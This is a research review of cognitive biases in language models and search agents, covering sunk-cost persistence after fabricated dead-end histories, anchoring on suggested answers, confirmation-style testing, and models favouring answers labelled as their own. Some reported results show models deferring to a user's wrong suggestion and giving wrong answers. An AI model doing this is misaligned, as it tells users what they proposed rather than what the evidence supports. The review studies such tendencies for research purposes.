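where *a*₁ is the answer about the model's own decision, *a*₂ is the answer about somebody else's, and *k* is either 1 or −1, chosen so that positive scores match the human bias. For example, a model that answers 70% for its own decision and 80% for another person's would score about 0.12.

The average score for escalation was 0.07, twentieth among the 30 biases. GPT-4o mini had the highest score, at 0.17, and GPT-4o scored 0.12. Eighteen of the 20 models scored above zero, and none was clearly below it. A baseline that picked answers at random scored 0.01. These models, all from 2024 or earlier, seem to have been slightly inclined to stand by decisions described as their own.

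That tendency isn't necessarily irrational. A manager who made a decision usually knows reasons for it that don't appear in a short description, and a model may answer as if it had such reasons. It might also hesitate to overturn another person's decision because it lacks the authority, which would push the score the other way. The model also has very little responsibility in this test, because it only reads that it made the decision. In Study 1 of *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, the model did make the choice, and the effect went slightly in the opposite direction. That study also added a threat to the executive's job, so the two results don't directly conflict.

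### Newer models and a possible sign error

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave part of this test to seven newer models or model settings from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The experiment used five of the escalation scenarios and asked each question ten times. The average score was −0.070 (95% interval −0.119 to −0.031), a difference of about seven percentage points on an 11-point scale. Kraishan interprets the negative sign as a reversal, meaning that the models were more willing to change their own decisions than other people's. The effect was in the same direction for all seven, but with only five scenarios it was not statistically significant after correction for testing six biases.

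The reversal may come from the formula. Malberg and colleagues subtract the answer about someone else's decision from the answer about the model's own, while Kraishan subtracts in the opposite order. Both then multiply the result by *k*, and Kraishan describes taking the value of *k* from the original dataset.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of changing its own decision and a 70% chance of changing somebody else's, which is the human pattern. Without the division that puts scores on a common scale, the original calculation is 60 − 70 = −10, so *k* has to be −1 to make the score positive. If the order is reversed, the calculation is 70 − 60 = 10, and the same *k* makes the score −10, so the human pattern is scored as its opposite.

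Other results in the same experiment support this suspicion. Average scores in the original test and Kraishan's were 0.41 and −0.34 for framing, 0.33 and −0.59 for loss aversion, and 0.15 and −0.14 for confirmation bias. Kraishan suggests that newer training methods may have pushed models past neutrality. That is possible, but a flipped sign would more simply explain why so many biases reversed at once. Anchoring, the tendency to be drawn toward a number mentioned earlier, was positive in both tests, but it may not be affected in the same way because the original formula can measure distance from a reference value.

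If the sign is wrong, the newer models have the same slight tendency as the older ones to stand by their own decisions. Checking the value of *k* for the five scenarios would settle this.

Kraishan mainly tested whether more reasoning reduces bias. The models that can reason before answering had limits of up to 8,192 tokens, although they often used far fewer. Longer reasoning did not reliably change the escalation score in either direction, so this result would hold even if the score's sign were flipped.

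Prompts meant to reduce bias may not help much either. When Huang and colleagues tried them on questions from Malberg's dataset, the models' answers became slightly worse on average. That average covers several biases, so the effect on escalation is unclear.

The tendency may begin early in a model's training. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge collection of text, then finetune it on examples of how to follow instructions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two older models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and finetuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They tested the resulting models for 32 biases, including all 30 from Malberg's dataset. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same finetuning data. Itzhak and colleagues compared overall patterns, so a single weak bias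 such as escalation could still have a different origin.

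## Agents that have already spent steps on a dead end

gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect in written scenarios that sum up a past investment in a sentence or two. But when an agent is in the middle of a long task, its earlier searches and their results fill much of its context, and often nobody has told it that the work is leading nowhere. Researchers can also measure its persistence by what it does next, rather than by what a model predicts it would do.

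*OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, includes an analysis of 47 failed attempts by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the agent settled early on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. In 13, it kept repeating invalid actions after explicit feedback that they didn't work. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that each step off the usual route to a solution raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next step would also be off it.

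Agents can get stuck for simpler reasons than sunk cost, so these findings don't establish a sunk-cost effect. An agent that has gone off course may need several steps to get back, and an agent that hasn't found a better strategy can't switch to it. Ruling out these explanations requires a control without the earlier steps.

### Ten searches along a false trail

Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu of Amazon Web Services used such a control in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, which covers ten models from five developers. For the sunk-cost experiment, they generated 200 small worlds of fictional people and organisations, each described in 19 to 29 very short documents. Because the facts are invented, the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The agent can search by keyword, which returns up to three titles with snippets, or open a document in full. It can take up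 to 12 of these actions before it must answer.

In one world, the agent has to find out which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer. The first states that the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory's delegation, and the second identifies the delegation's leader, Dagny Hollman, as the curator. The third states that Hollman left the observatory in 1951 and set up an organisation in Harrowgate. The fourth names Hollman as founding director of Cobalt Laboratories, established in Harrowgate that year. Another trail leads from the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, which has no connection to the answer.

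In the dead-end condition, the agent's context begins with ten fabricated searches along the Kalvane trail and the results the search tool actually returns for them. A user message then asks the agent to continue its investigation "from where you left off" and answer the question. The fabricated searches don't count toward the agent's 12 actions, so it has as many left as an agent that starts fresh.

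Xiao and Yu count an agent as having switched if at least one of its own searches returns mostly documents from the productive trail. They compare the dead-end condition with one that has no history and one that has the neutral history of equal length described earlier.

### Separating the dead end from the length

The neutral history makes it possible to divide the drop in switching into two parts:

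**total drop = (no history − neutral history) + (neutral history − dead-end history)**

The drop in switching can be split into the effect of having a long history of any kind and the effect of the dead end itself. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Of the 76.5-percentage-point drop, 13 points come from length and 63.5 from the dead end. Without the neutral history for comparison, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of the dead end.

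| Model | No history | Neutral history | Dead-end history | Drop due to the dead end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Next | 100% | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 points |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 points |
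| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, is missing from the table because its safety system blocks fabricated tool histories. The drop is statistically significant for every model shown except MiniMax M2.5, but most drops are small. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, failed to switch in only 7 of 197 worlds. The average drop across the nine models is about 14 points, and Qwen3-Next accounts for half of it.

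The 100% rates could hide an effect of length, which might matter more in a harder task, just as an obvious case for stopping can hide a sunk-cost effect in a written scenario. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) suggests that the harm from inserted text depends on the kind of work. Inserted text hurt the model's ability to maintain a running count much more than its performance on the small task at each step. The paper also argues for comparisons with an irrelevant block of text at least as long as the inserted one.

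Even at equal length, the two kinds of history differ in another way. The neutral searches are about unrelated people and organisations, so the agent still has to start work on the question. The dead-end searches look like a sensible investigation, and in the Norwick world they lead to the name of an organisation, Meridian Analytics. An agent that takes this for the answer might stop searching, and Xiao and Yu would count it as failing to switch. That agent would have been misled by the evidence rather than reluctant to give up its earlier work. Adding a document to the history that rules out Kalvane as the curator would help separate these two explanations.

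### Commitment or imitation

If the effect came from sunk costs, it should grow with the amount of work already done. Xiao and Yu also tested histories of two and five dead-end searches. Qwen3-Next already switched much less often after two, while the other models' switching declined slightly or not at all over the whole range. A large effect after two searches suggests that the direction of the earlier work matters more than the amount, although a sunk-cost effect could also level off quickly.

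Telling the model that the earlier work was its own made no detectable difference either. For this comparison, Xiao and Yu replaced the fabricated tool calls with a written list of the same steps. One version introduced the steps as work the model had done so far, and the other as notes from a previous assistant. None of the ten models switched significantly less when the work was presented as its own. The largest difference was in the opposite direction. Qwen3-Next switched 8 percentage points less when the work was presented as a previous assistant's, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

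This is evidence against the idea that agents defend work because it is theirs, but for some models it is very weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each showed a difference of exactly zero, with narrow intervals that are consistent with switching in practically every world under both labels. If so, the written notes had no effect on them that ownership could have strengthened. Qwen3-Next's result is more informative because its switching clearly varied. Ownership does affect some models when they reconsider an earlier answer, as the next section describes.

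Opus 5 failed to switch in 15% of worlds when the earlier searches appeared as its own tool calls. If it really did switch nearly every time after reading about the same searches in notes, the form of the history matters a great deal. The sunk cost should be the same in both forms, but ten tool calls in a row also set a pattern that the model may simply be continuing.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents copy their own earlier turns because they treat them as examples of how to do the task. They tested three small models in eight environments, including mazes and online shopping. They compared agents that kept their whole history with agents whose history was cut to the latest round once it reached 12 rounds. Although cutting the history also removes useful information, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.4 to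 68.9 and its maze score from 39 to 83.

Those scores alone can't distinguish imitation from a sunk-cost effect, because deleting the history removes both the pattern and the record of past effort. So Wan and colleagues also measured attention, which controls how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. As the history grew, the model attended more to its own earlier responses, while its attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. It attended especially strongly to tokens at about the same position in those earlier responses, as if it were filling in a template. This fits imitation well, but attention patterns don't prove what caused an agent's choices.

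More direct evidence comes from an experiment that gave models nothing to commit to. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with fabricated ones and varied how many were wrong. They kept the number of turns the same, so context length couldn't explain any difference in the results.

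The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with length, but they too made more mistakes when the history was full of them. A wrong sum isn't an investment anyone would want to protect, so a history of errors can lead a model to repeat bad work even without any sunk cost.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for successful results may weaken the models' tendency to continue the text, or that the models may work out each turn afresh. Xiao and Yu tested the "Instruct" version of Qwen3-Next, which answers without a long thinking phase, and this could be why the dead end affected it so much. But the nine models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

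The instruction to continue "from where you left off" is an even simpler possible explanation. In the dead-end condition, an agent that follows it literally will keep investigating Kalvane. In the neutral condition, the instruction has little effect because the earlier searches form no line of inquiry to continue. Some of Qwen3-Next's 63.5 points may therefore come from following this instruction, and matching the length can't remove that effect. Xiao and Yu never varied the wording. Asking the agent only to answer the question would show how much the instruction contributes.

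Another experiment could directly test whether an agent is imitating its history or is committed to its past effort. The fabricated history would change direction after every two searches, and each new direction would fail. An agent that copies the pattern would change direction again, while one held back by past effort would have no reason to switch more readily than before.

### When the agent does the failed work itself

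An agent with a fabricated history has only read about the failed work, so Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version in which the history started empty. The search tool favoured dead-end documents for the first five searches, then behaved normally from the sixth on. They tested whether the agent would then find the productive trail.

Many agents never reached a normal search, because they answered early or spent their 12 actions opening documents. Opus 5 reached one in 199 of 200 worlds and switched in 85% of those. Haiku 4.5 did so in 76 worlds and switched in about half of them. The most surprising result is that Qwen3-Next, which was by far the most likely to stay on a fabricated trail, switched here in 24 of the 25 worlds where it reached a normal search.

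Qwen3-Next may still show the effect when it does the work itself. The 25 runs may be the ones in which it was least convinced by the false trail, while the runs that ended early may include those in which it was most stuck. It switched in only 12% of all 200 worlds, but the other 88% includes both runs that stopped after four searches and runs in which it had the chance to switch and didn't. The experiment also has no control in which the first five searches return neutral documents, so it can't show whether real work makes an agent more or less reluctant to switch than fabricated work does.

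### The fishing-net game

A game from psychology avoids the problem of fabricated histories because players build up their own progress. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024), 30 people filled fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish. Each turn, the player sees how much of each is on offer and chooses one kind. A net can hold only one kind, so a player who switches loses everything in it. A full net scores a point. The offers drift, with an occasional large jump, and the number of turns is fixed.

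The contents of the net aren't a pure sunk cost because they reduce the work that remains, as does money spent on a nearly finished project. Suppose a net holds 33 and already contains 20 crabs. If the offers stay at 2 crabs or 5 octopuses a turn, finishing with crab takes seven turns, and so does discarding the crabs and starting again with octopus. If the octopus offer jumps to 12, starting again takes only three. Persisting is a mistake only if the player would do better by switching, even after losing what is in the net.

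Holton and colleagues calculated the value of abandoning the current goal with a program that simulates many possible futures and estimates which choice would fill the net fastest. A player's indifference point is the value at which they are equally likely to switch and to stay. For an ideal player it is 0. A player with a positive indifference point carries on even when switching would be better, and a player with a negative one gives up too soon.

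People carried on too long, and the tendency grew stronger as the net filled up. In Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, five models from 2025 played a text version of 300 turns, with 40 games each:

| Player | Average indifference point | Average nets filled |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
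| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | too high to calculate | fewer than people |

GPT-5 persisted significantly more than people did and lost points by switching too late. When it did switch, it chose the best alternative about as often as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persisted far more than GPT-5, switching in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to predict human behavior, was the only one that gave up too soon, though it also had trouble producing valid answers.

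These results show that some models persist too long with goals they chose themselves, but the cause is as uncertain as it is for the search agents. Every prompt lists all the earlier rounds, so if a model has been collecting crab, its prompt contains many lines recording that choice. A model that simply copied the last line would show the same persistence.

Another game in the same study makes imitation a plausible explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior. Players chose which potion to brew and tried to discover its recipe. Claude chose the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, although it got the recipe right in only 7% of its attempts. It had made almost no progress, so it is very unlikely that it repeated its choices to protect that progress.

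GPT-5's result may have more to do with calculation. Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the potion game, and they describe the fishing game as a similar setup. Working out whether to abandon a half-full net is difficult without reasoning, and a model that skips the calculation might carry on fishing. Starting a model with a half-full net but no list of earlier choices would help separate these explanations, because it would keep the stakes the same while removing the pattern to copy.

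The human result has an alternative explanation too. People may carry on partly because they stop noticing the alternatives, not only because they hate to waste what they have collected. Holton and colleagues found that players who paid more attention to their current goal persisted longer, and that tempting alternatives influenced players less as the net filled up. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, persisted less and did better at the game.

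Molinaro and colleagues point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro may have trained on the human data, which are public, so contamination is possible here too.

### Starting from a wrong guess

An agent can also pursue a wrong answer because somebody suggests it. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the user asks who wrote a fictional work called the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one version, the user also says they think it was Maren Corvane, but they are unsure and ask the agent to check. The correct answer is Dagny Vantiel. Three documents support each name, but those for Vantiel are firsthand records from the time, while those for Corvane were written later. The agent can take eight actions.

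The wrong suggestion made six models significantly less accurate, by up to 43.5 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no significant loss. Xiao and Yu left out Fable 5 because it returned many empty responses, more in one condition than in the other.

The search records show where each of the six went wrong. An agent has to find a document that supports the right answer, open it, and then believe it:

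| Model | Accuracy lost | Found opposing evidence (without → with suggestion) | Opened it (without → with suggestion) | Main point of failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | Finding it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | Finding it |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | Opening it |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | After opening it |
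| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | After opening it |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | After opening it |

The two OpenAI models rarely saw the opposing evidence because they searched for the suggested name. 79% of Luna's queries contained the wrong name when it was suggested, compared with 14% when it wasn't. The search tool matches keywords, so those queries brought up documents about Corvane. Searching this way has the same effect as looking only for support, but it may just be a clumsy way of checking what the user asked about. A search engine that also matched meaning might reduce this effect.

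MiniMax M2.5 sometimes failed even after it opened opposing evidence. In 45% of the 135 worlds where it did so, it gave an incorrect answer that mentioned the suggested name, compared with 23% without any suggestion. The model may have been deferring to the user rather than defending a belief of its own.

Xiao and Yu also had agents state their own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy didn't fall significantly for any model and rose by 9.5 points for GLM-5. This may be weak evidence that agents aren't attached to their own guesses, because a model has little to go on when it guesses the author of a fictional work, and its hypothesis may have been too vague to mislead it.

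Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis affected models very differently. It raised Sol's accuracy by 40 points, nearly enough to make up for the accuracy it had lost. GLM-5 gained 30 points even though it opened opposing evidence about as often as before, so the instruction probably changed how it weighed what it read. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate, which shows that finding such evidence helps only if the agent can judge which side is better supported.

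The order of search results can also lead an agent to a wrong answer. In a further experiment, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results and swapped the positions of two documents, one supporting the right answer and one the wrong answer. Nine models adopted the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 points more often when the document supporting it was on top. Fable 5's result was inconclusive because of missing responses. When the models had all the evidence in full from the start, order made a detectable difference only for Qwen3-Next.

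MiniMax M2.5 had the largest increase, 66 points, even though it was the only model that the dead-end history didn't affect. An agent's tendency to continue down a dead end apparently has a different cause from its tendency to trust the first thing it finds.

### Testing only what fits

These experiments give the agent a hypothesis or steer it toward one. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) let models form their own, using a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule, and proposes other triples to learn whether they fit too. Somebody who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and get a yes. But Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so the player could discover the mistake only by trying a triple that broke the suspected rule, such as 1,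 2, 3.

Wason measured this by dividing the number of tests that contradicted a person's current guess by the number that fit it. Among 29 people, those whose first announced rule was correct had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the rest. Jhaveri and colleagues used newly written rules and gave models up to 45 tests per game. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without a thinking mode, making 11 setups. The ratio was below 1 in every setup, ranging from 0.14 (about one contradicting test in eight) to 0.72.

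A low ratio isn't always a fault. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test that fits your guess can still prove it wrong if the real rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but say that their hidden rules are generally broad. Even so, their own examples show that such tests can be useful. One game starts from −9, 55, −71, and the hidden rule may be that all the numbers are odd or that they have mixed signs. If a model guesses "all odd" and tries 1, 3, 5, which fits that guess, but the real rule is mixed signs, the answer will be no, which rules out the guess.

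Models with higher ratios tended to discover more rules. But turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3 32B's success from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern, so better reasoning can evidently make up for one-sided testing.

Two kinds of prompt, both borrowed from research on people, helped the models that think before answering. The first is an instruction to take a property of the model's last triple and try the opposite. The second is an instruction to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised the discovery rate from 42% to 56% on average, which matches the results for the six setups with thinking. In the other five setups, the average rose from about 19% to 25% with the first prompt and fell to 13% with the second.

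No condition has models test somebody else's hypothesis, so the experiment doesn't show that they favour a hypothesis because it is their own. But it suggests that the habit of trying something different can carry over to other tasks. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own number-game responses, written with the prompt about opposites, then gave it problems from a mathematics competition, with up to five more attempts at each one it got wrong. It solved 60% of them, compared with 33% without the training. With the same training, Qwen3-32B solved 80% rather than 73%, a difference small enough to be chance.

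## Holding on to an answer the model can see it gave

People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Researchers could measure this choice-supportive bias by comparing people who remember their choice with people who don't, but volunteers usually remember. A language model has access to its earlier answer only if that answer is in its context, so an experimenter can delete the answer and ask again.

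### The same question twice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method on Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. Gemma replied with a single letter and no reasoning.

The experimenters then prompted Gemma again for a final answer. This second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described another model, trained on the same data, that answered such questions correctly 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. This adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's first one, disagreed with it, or was also blanked out. The experimenters invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy. This made 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions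 in each.

The table gives the share of cases in which Gemma's final answer differed from its first:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | close to 0% | 0% |
| All advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.)

Blank advice gives the cleanest comparison because Gemma learned nothing new between the two answers. Some changes are expected when the first answer is hidden, since the software samples each answer and may pick a different letter the second time. Showing Gemma its first answer eliminated these changes.

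The wording of the prompt may have contributed. Both versions included a statement that Gemma could change its original answer if it wanted to. This makes keeping the answer the default when it is visible, but when it is hidden, the prompt doesn't show which letter would count as a change. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test a version that simply asks for a final answer.

The experimenters tested whether Gemma was copying its first answer without processing the question again. In a much easier task, Gemma had to pick which of two numbers was even, and in some trials the experimenters replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answer. This rules out blind copying, but not a milder tendency to copy when unsure. Gemma can identify even numbers, and that ability could easily override a tendency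 to copy that still determines its answer when it is guessing a latitude.

Another possible explanation is that models give more weight to text in their context than to what they learned in training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues put 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that Gemma had all the information it needed there. Gemma still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% of the time) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

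### Reading confidence from token probabilities

A model's confidence in its answer can fall even when the answer stays the same, so Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence too. They used the probabilities Gemma assigned to "a" and "b" as the next token after "My answer is:".

These raw probabilities are too extreme to use directly. A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To bring Gemma closer to this, Kumaran and colleagues gave it 40,000 separate questions and found that its confidence best matched its accuracy at a temperature of 3.3. At that temperature, a raw probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, becomes odds of about 4 to 1 (99^(1/3.3) ≈ 4), or 80% confidence. Confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of nine percentage points.

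Across all types of advice, seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. With blank advice, Gemma's average confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden and 21 points too high when it was visible.

Asking a model to state its confidence could have given a different result. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later choose between giving a user that answer and saying "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities generally predicted both about equally well.

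The choice of measure may also explain some conflicting results in newer models. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the confidence models stated over five turns as they built on their own answers. Stated confidence fell by about three percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and didn't change significantly in GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. On factual and technical questions, however, it started at 98% to 100%, so it could hardly rise.

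*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured the token probabilities of Qwen3-VL-8B as it answered the same questions repeatedly with its earlier reasoning and answers in view. After one round, the probability of its answer rose to nearly 100%, although the model wasn't becoming more accurate. The test didn't include a version with the earlier answers hidden, so some of the increase could come from the additional reasoning.

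### How much advice should count

Gemma's confidence fell much further when the adviser disagreed than it rose when the adviser agreed. An ideal reasoner's confidence would often do the same, so this difference is not necessarily a bias.

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and hears from an adviser who is right 70% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

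**confidence after agreement = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 90%**

**confidence after disagreement = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%**

Disagreement should therefore lower confidence by 17 points, while agreement should raise it by only 10. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, since agreement multiplies the odds of being right by 7/3 and disagreement divides them by the same factor, but a model already at 80% confidence has less room to go up than down.

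For this reason, Kumaran and colleagues divided each observed shift by the shift that Bayes' rule prescribes, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, the ratio was 2.58 for disagreement and 1.095 for agreement. If those averages applied to the example above, the model would drop from 80% to about 36% after disagreement and rise to about 91% after agreement. When Gemma could see its first answer, the ratio for disagreement was still 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing it.

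The ratio is undefined when an adviser is right half the time on a two-option question, because the advice then provides no information and the ideal shift is zero. Kumaran and colleagues report averages over all accuracy levels without saying how they handled those cases.

A simpler comparison avoids this problem. When an adviser disagrees, an ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. If the adviser is right half the time, the reasoner should keep any answer it thinks is better than a guess. With such an adviser and its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 77%. That threshold should have matched the adviser's accuracy, but it was 92% for an adviser who was right 60% of the time and 96% for one who was right 70% of the time.

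Both comparisons assume the adviser's mistakes are independent of Gemma's. According to the prompt, the two models trained on the same data, so they might well make the same mistakes. For the model in the example, both agreement and disagreement should then count as weaker evidence, so Gemma's reaction to disagreement would look even more excessive.

These results are also evidence against one kind of confirmation bias, in which a model gives extra weight to advice that supports its view. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, it gave agreeing advice only slightly too much weight. When the answer was visible, its confidence was usually already above 90%, so the experiment couldn't detect much of an increase. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes the same difficulty with models that report 100% confidence before receiving any supporting evidence.

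Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiment with other models, using a harder set of latitude questions for the two from OpenAI:

| Model | Changed after disagreement (hidden → shown) | Drop in changes when shown, all advice | Rise in confidence when shown | Ratio for disagreement | Ratio for agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% → 39.2% | 19.4 points | 21 points | 2.58 | 1.095 |
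| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% → 39.2% | 16.7 points | 20 points | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% → 83.8% | 15.3 points | 14 points | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% → 36.2% | 24.5 points | not measured | not measured | not measured |

Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence because OpenAI doesn't release the model's token probabilities. When the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o, unlike the other models, changed visible answers almost as often as hidden ones. With blank advice, though, it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and only 0.7% of visible ones. A fifth model, from DeepSeek, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%). The researchers concluded that this model couldn't follow the advice, and they didn't analyse it further.

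### Whose answer it is

To test whether a visible answer influences a model simply because it is there, Kumaran and colleagues ran an ownership control, in which the prompt said that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that Gemma has an irrational tendency to stick with its own answers.

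But the control also warned Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the main experiment gave no such warning about Gemma's own answer. Gemma may have ignored the other model's answer because of the warning. Attaching the same warning to Gemma's own answer would have made the comparison fair.

If the result holds up, Gemma gives its own earlier answer more weight than another model's, when it should give it less. Another model's answer is new evidence if that model does better than guessing. Gemma's own one-letter answer adds nothing that Gemma couldn't compute again from the question.

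In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 78 moral dilemmas to judge on a seven-point scale. They then added a position to the prompt that was not the model's most likely answer and described it as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. Models were generally more influenced by the position when it was described as their own.

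Telling a model that it wrote an opposing argument can also make it give up its answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read an argument against an answer they had given. When told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, they changed their answer more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. All seven showed an increase, though it was tiny for some, including Llama 3.1 8B at 0.5 points. Together with the moral dilemmas, this suggests that models give more weight to any text labeled as their own, and that the label doesn't specifically make them defend their first answer.

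In other tests, it made little or no difference whether the answer was labeled as the model's own. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on multiple-choice questions. Before giving the model bad advice, Ni replayed its correct reasoning and answer, either as its own previous turn or as another participant's solution. Both versions helped the model keep its correct answer.

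Ni's replay included several sentences of reasoning, while Kumaran's gave Gemma only a letter. The models and questions also differ, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Running both comparisons on the same model would be a good start.

### When one answer affects a different question

An earlier answer can also influence how a model answers a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied this in 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 120 things, such as whether chess is a sport and whether chess is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's own first answer, kept everything else identical, and measured how the second answer differed between the two versions.

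Changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. The second answer itself often stayed the same, because in about two-thirds of the question pairs the model already assigned it a probability of at least 99%.

Armstrong calls the effect self-commitment, but a first "yes" often made a second "yes" *less* likely. This happened for most pairs of questions in 15 of the 19 models that had been trained to follow instructions. It is sometimes sensible, since someone who has just said that chess is a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the meaning of the questions can't explain everything, because one Qwen3 model reversed its behavior when only the instructions changed. A first "yes" made a second one more likely in 12% of pairs when the prompt asked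 the model to answer as a random adult taking a survey, and in 81% when the prompt asked it to be a helpful assistant.

Armstrong also looked for the source of the effect inside the models. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Armstrong subtracted the numbers at a "No" from those at a "Yes" and averaged the differences over many questions. The result is called a direction, a particular way all the numbers shift together. Armstrong then fixed the models' position along this direction at an average value, so it no longer varied with the first answer. At most 17% of the effect remained in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left at least 75% of the effect in the models trained to follow instructions.

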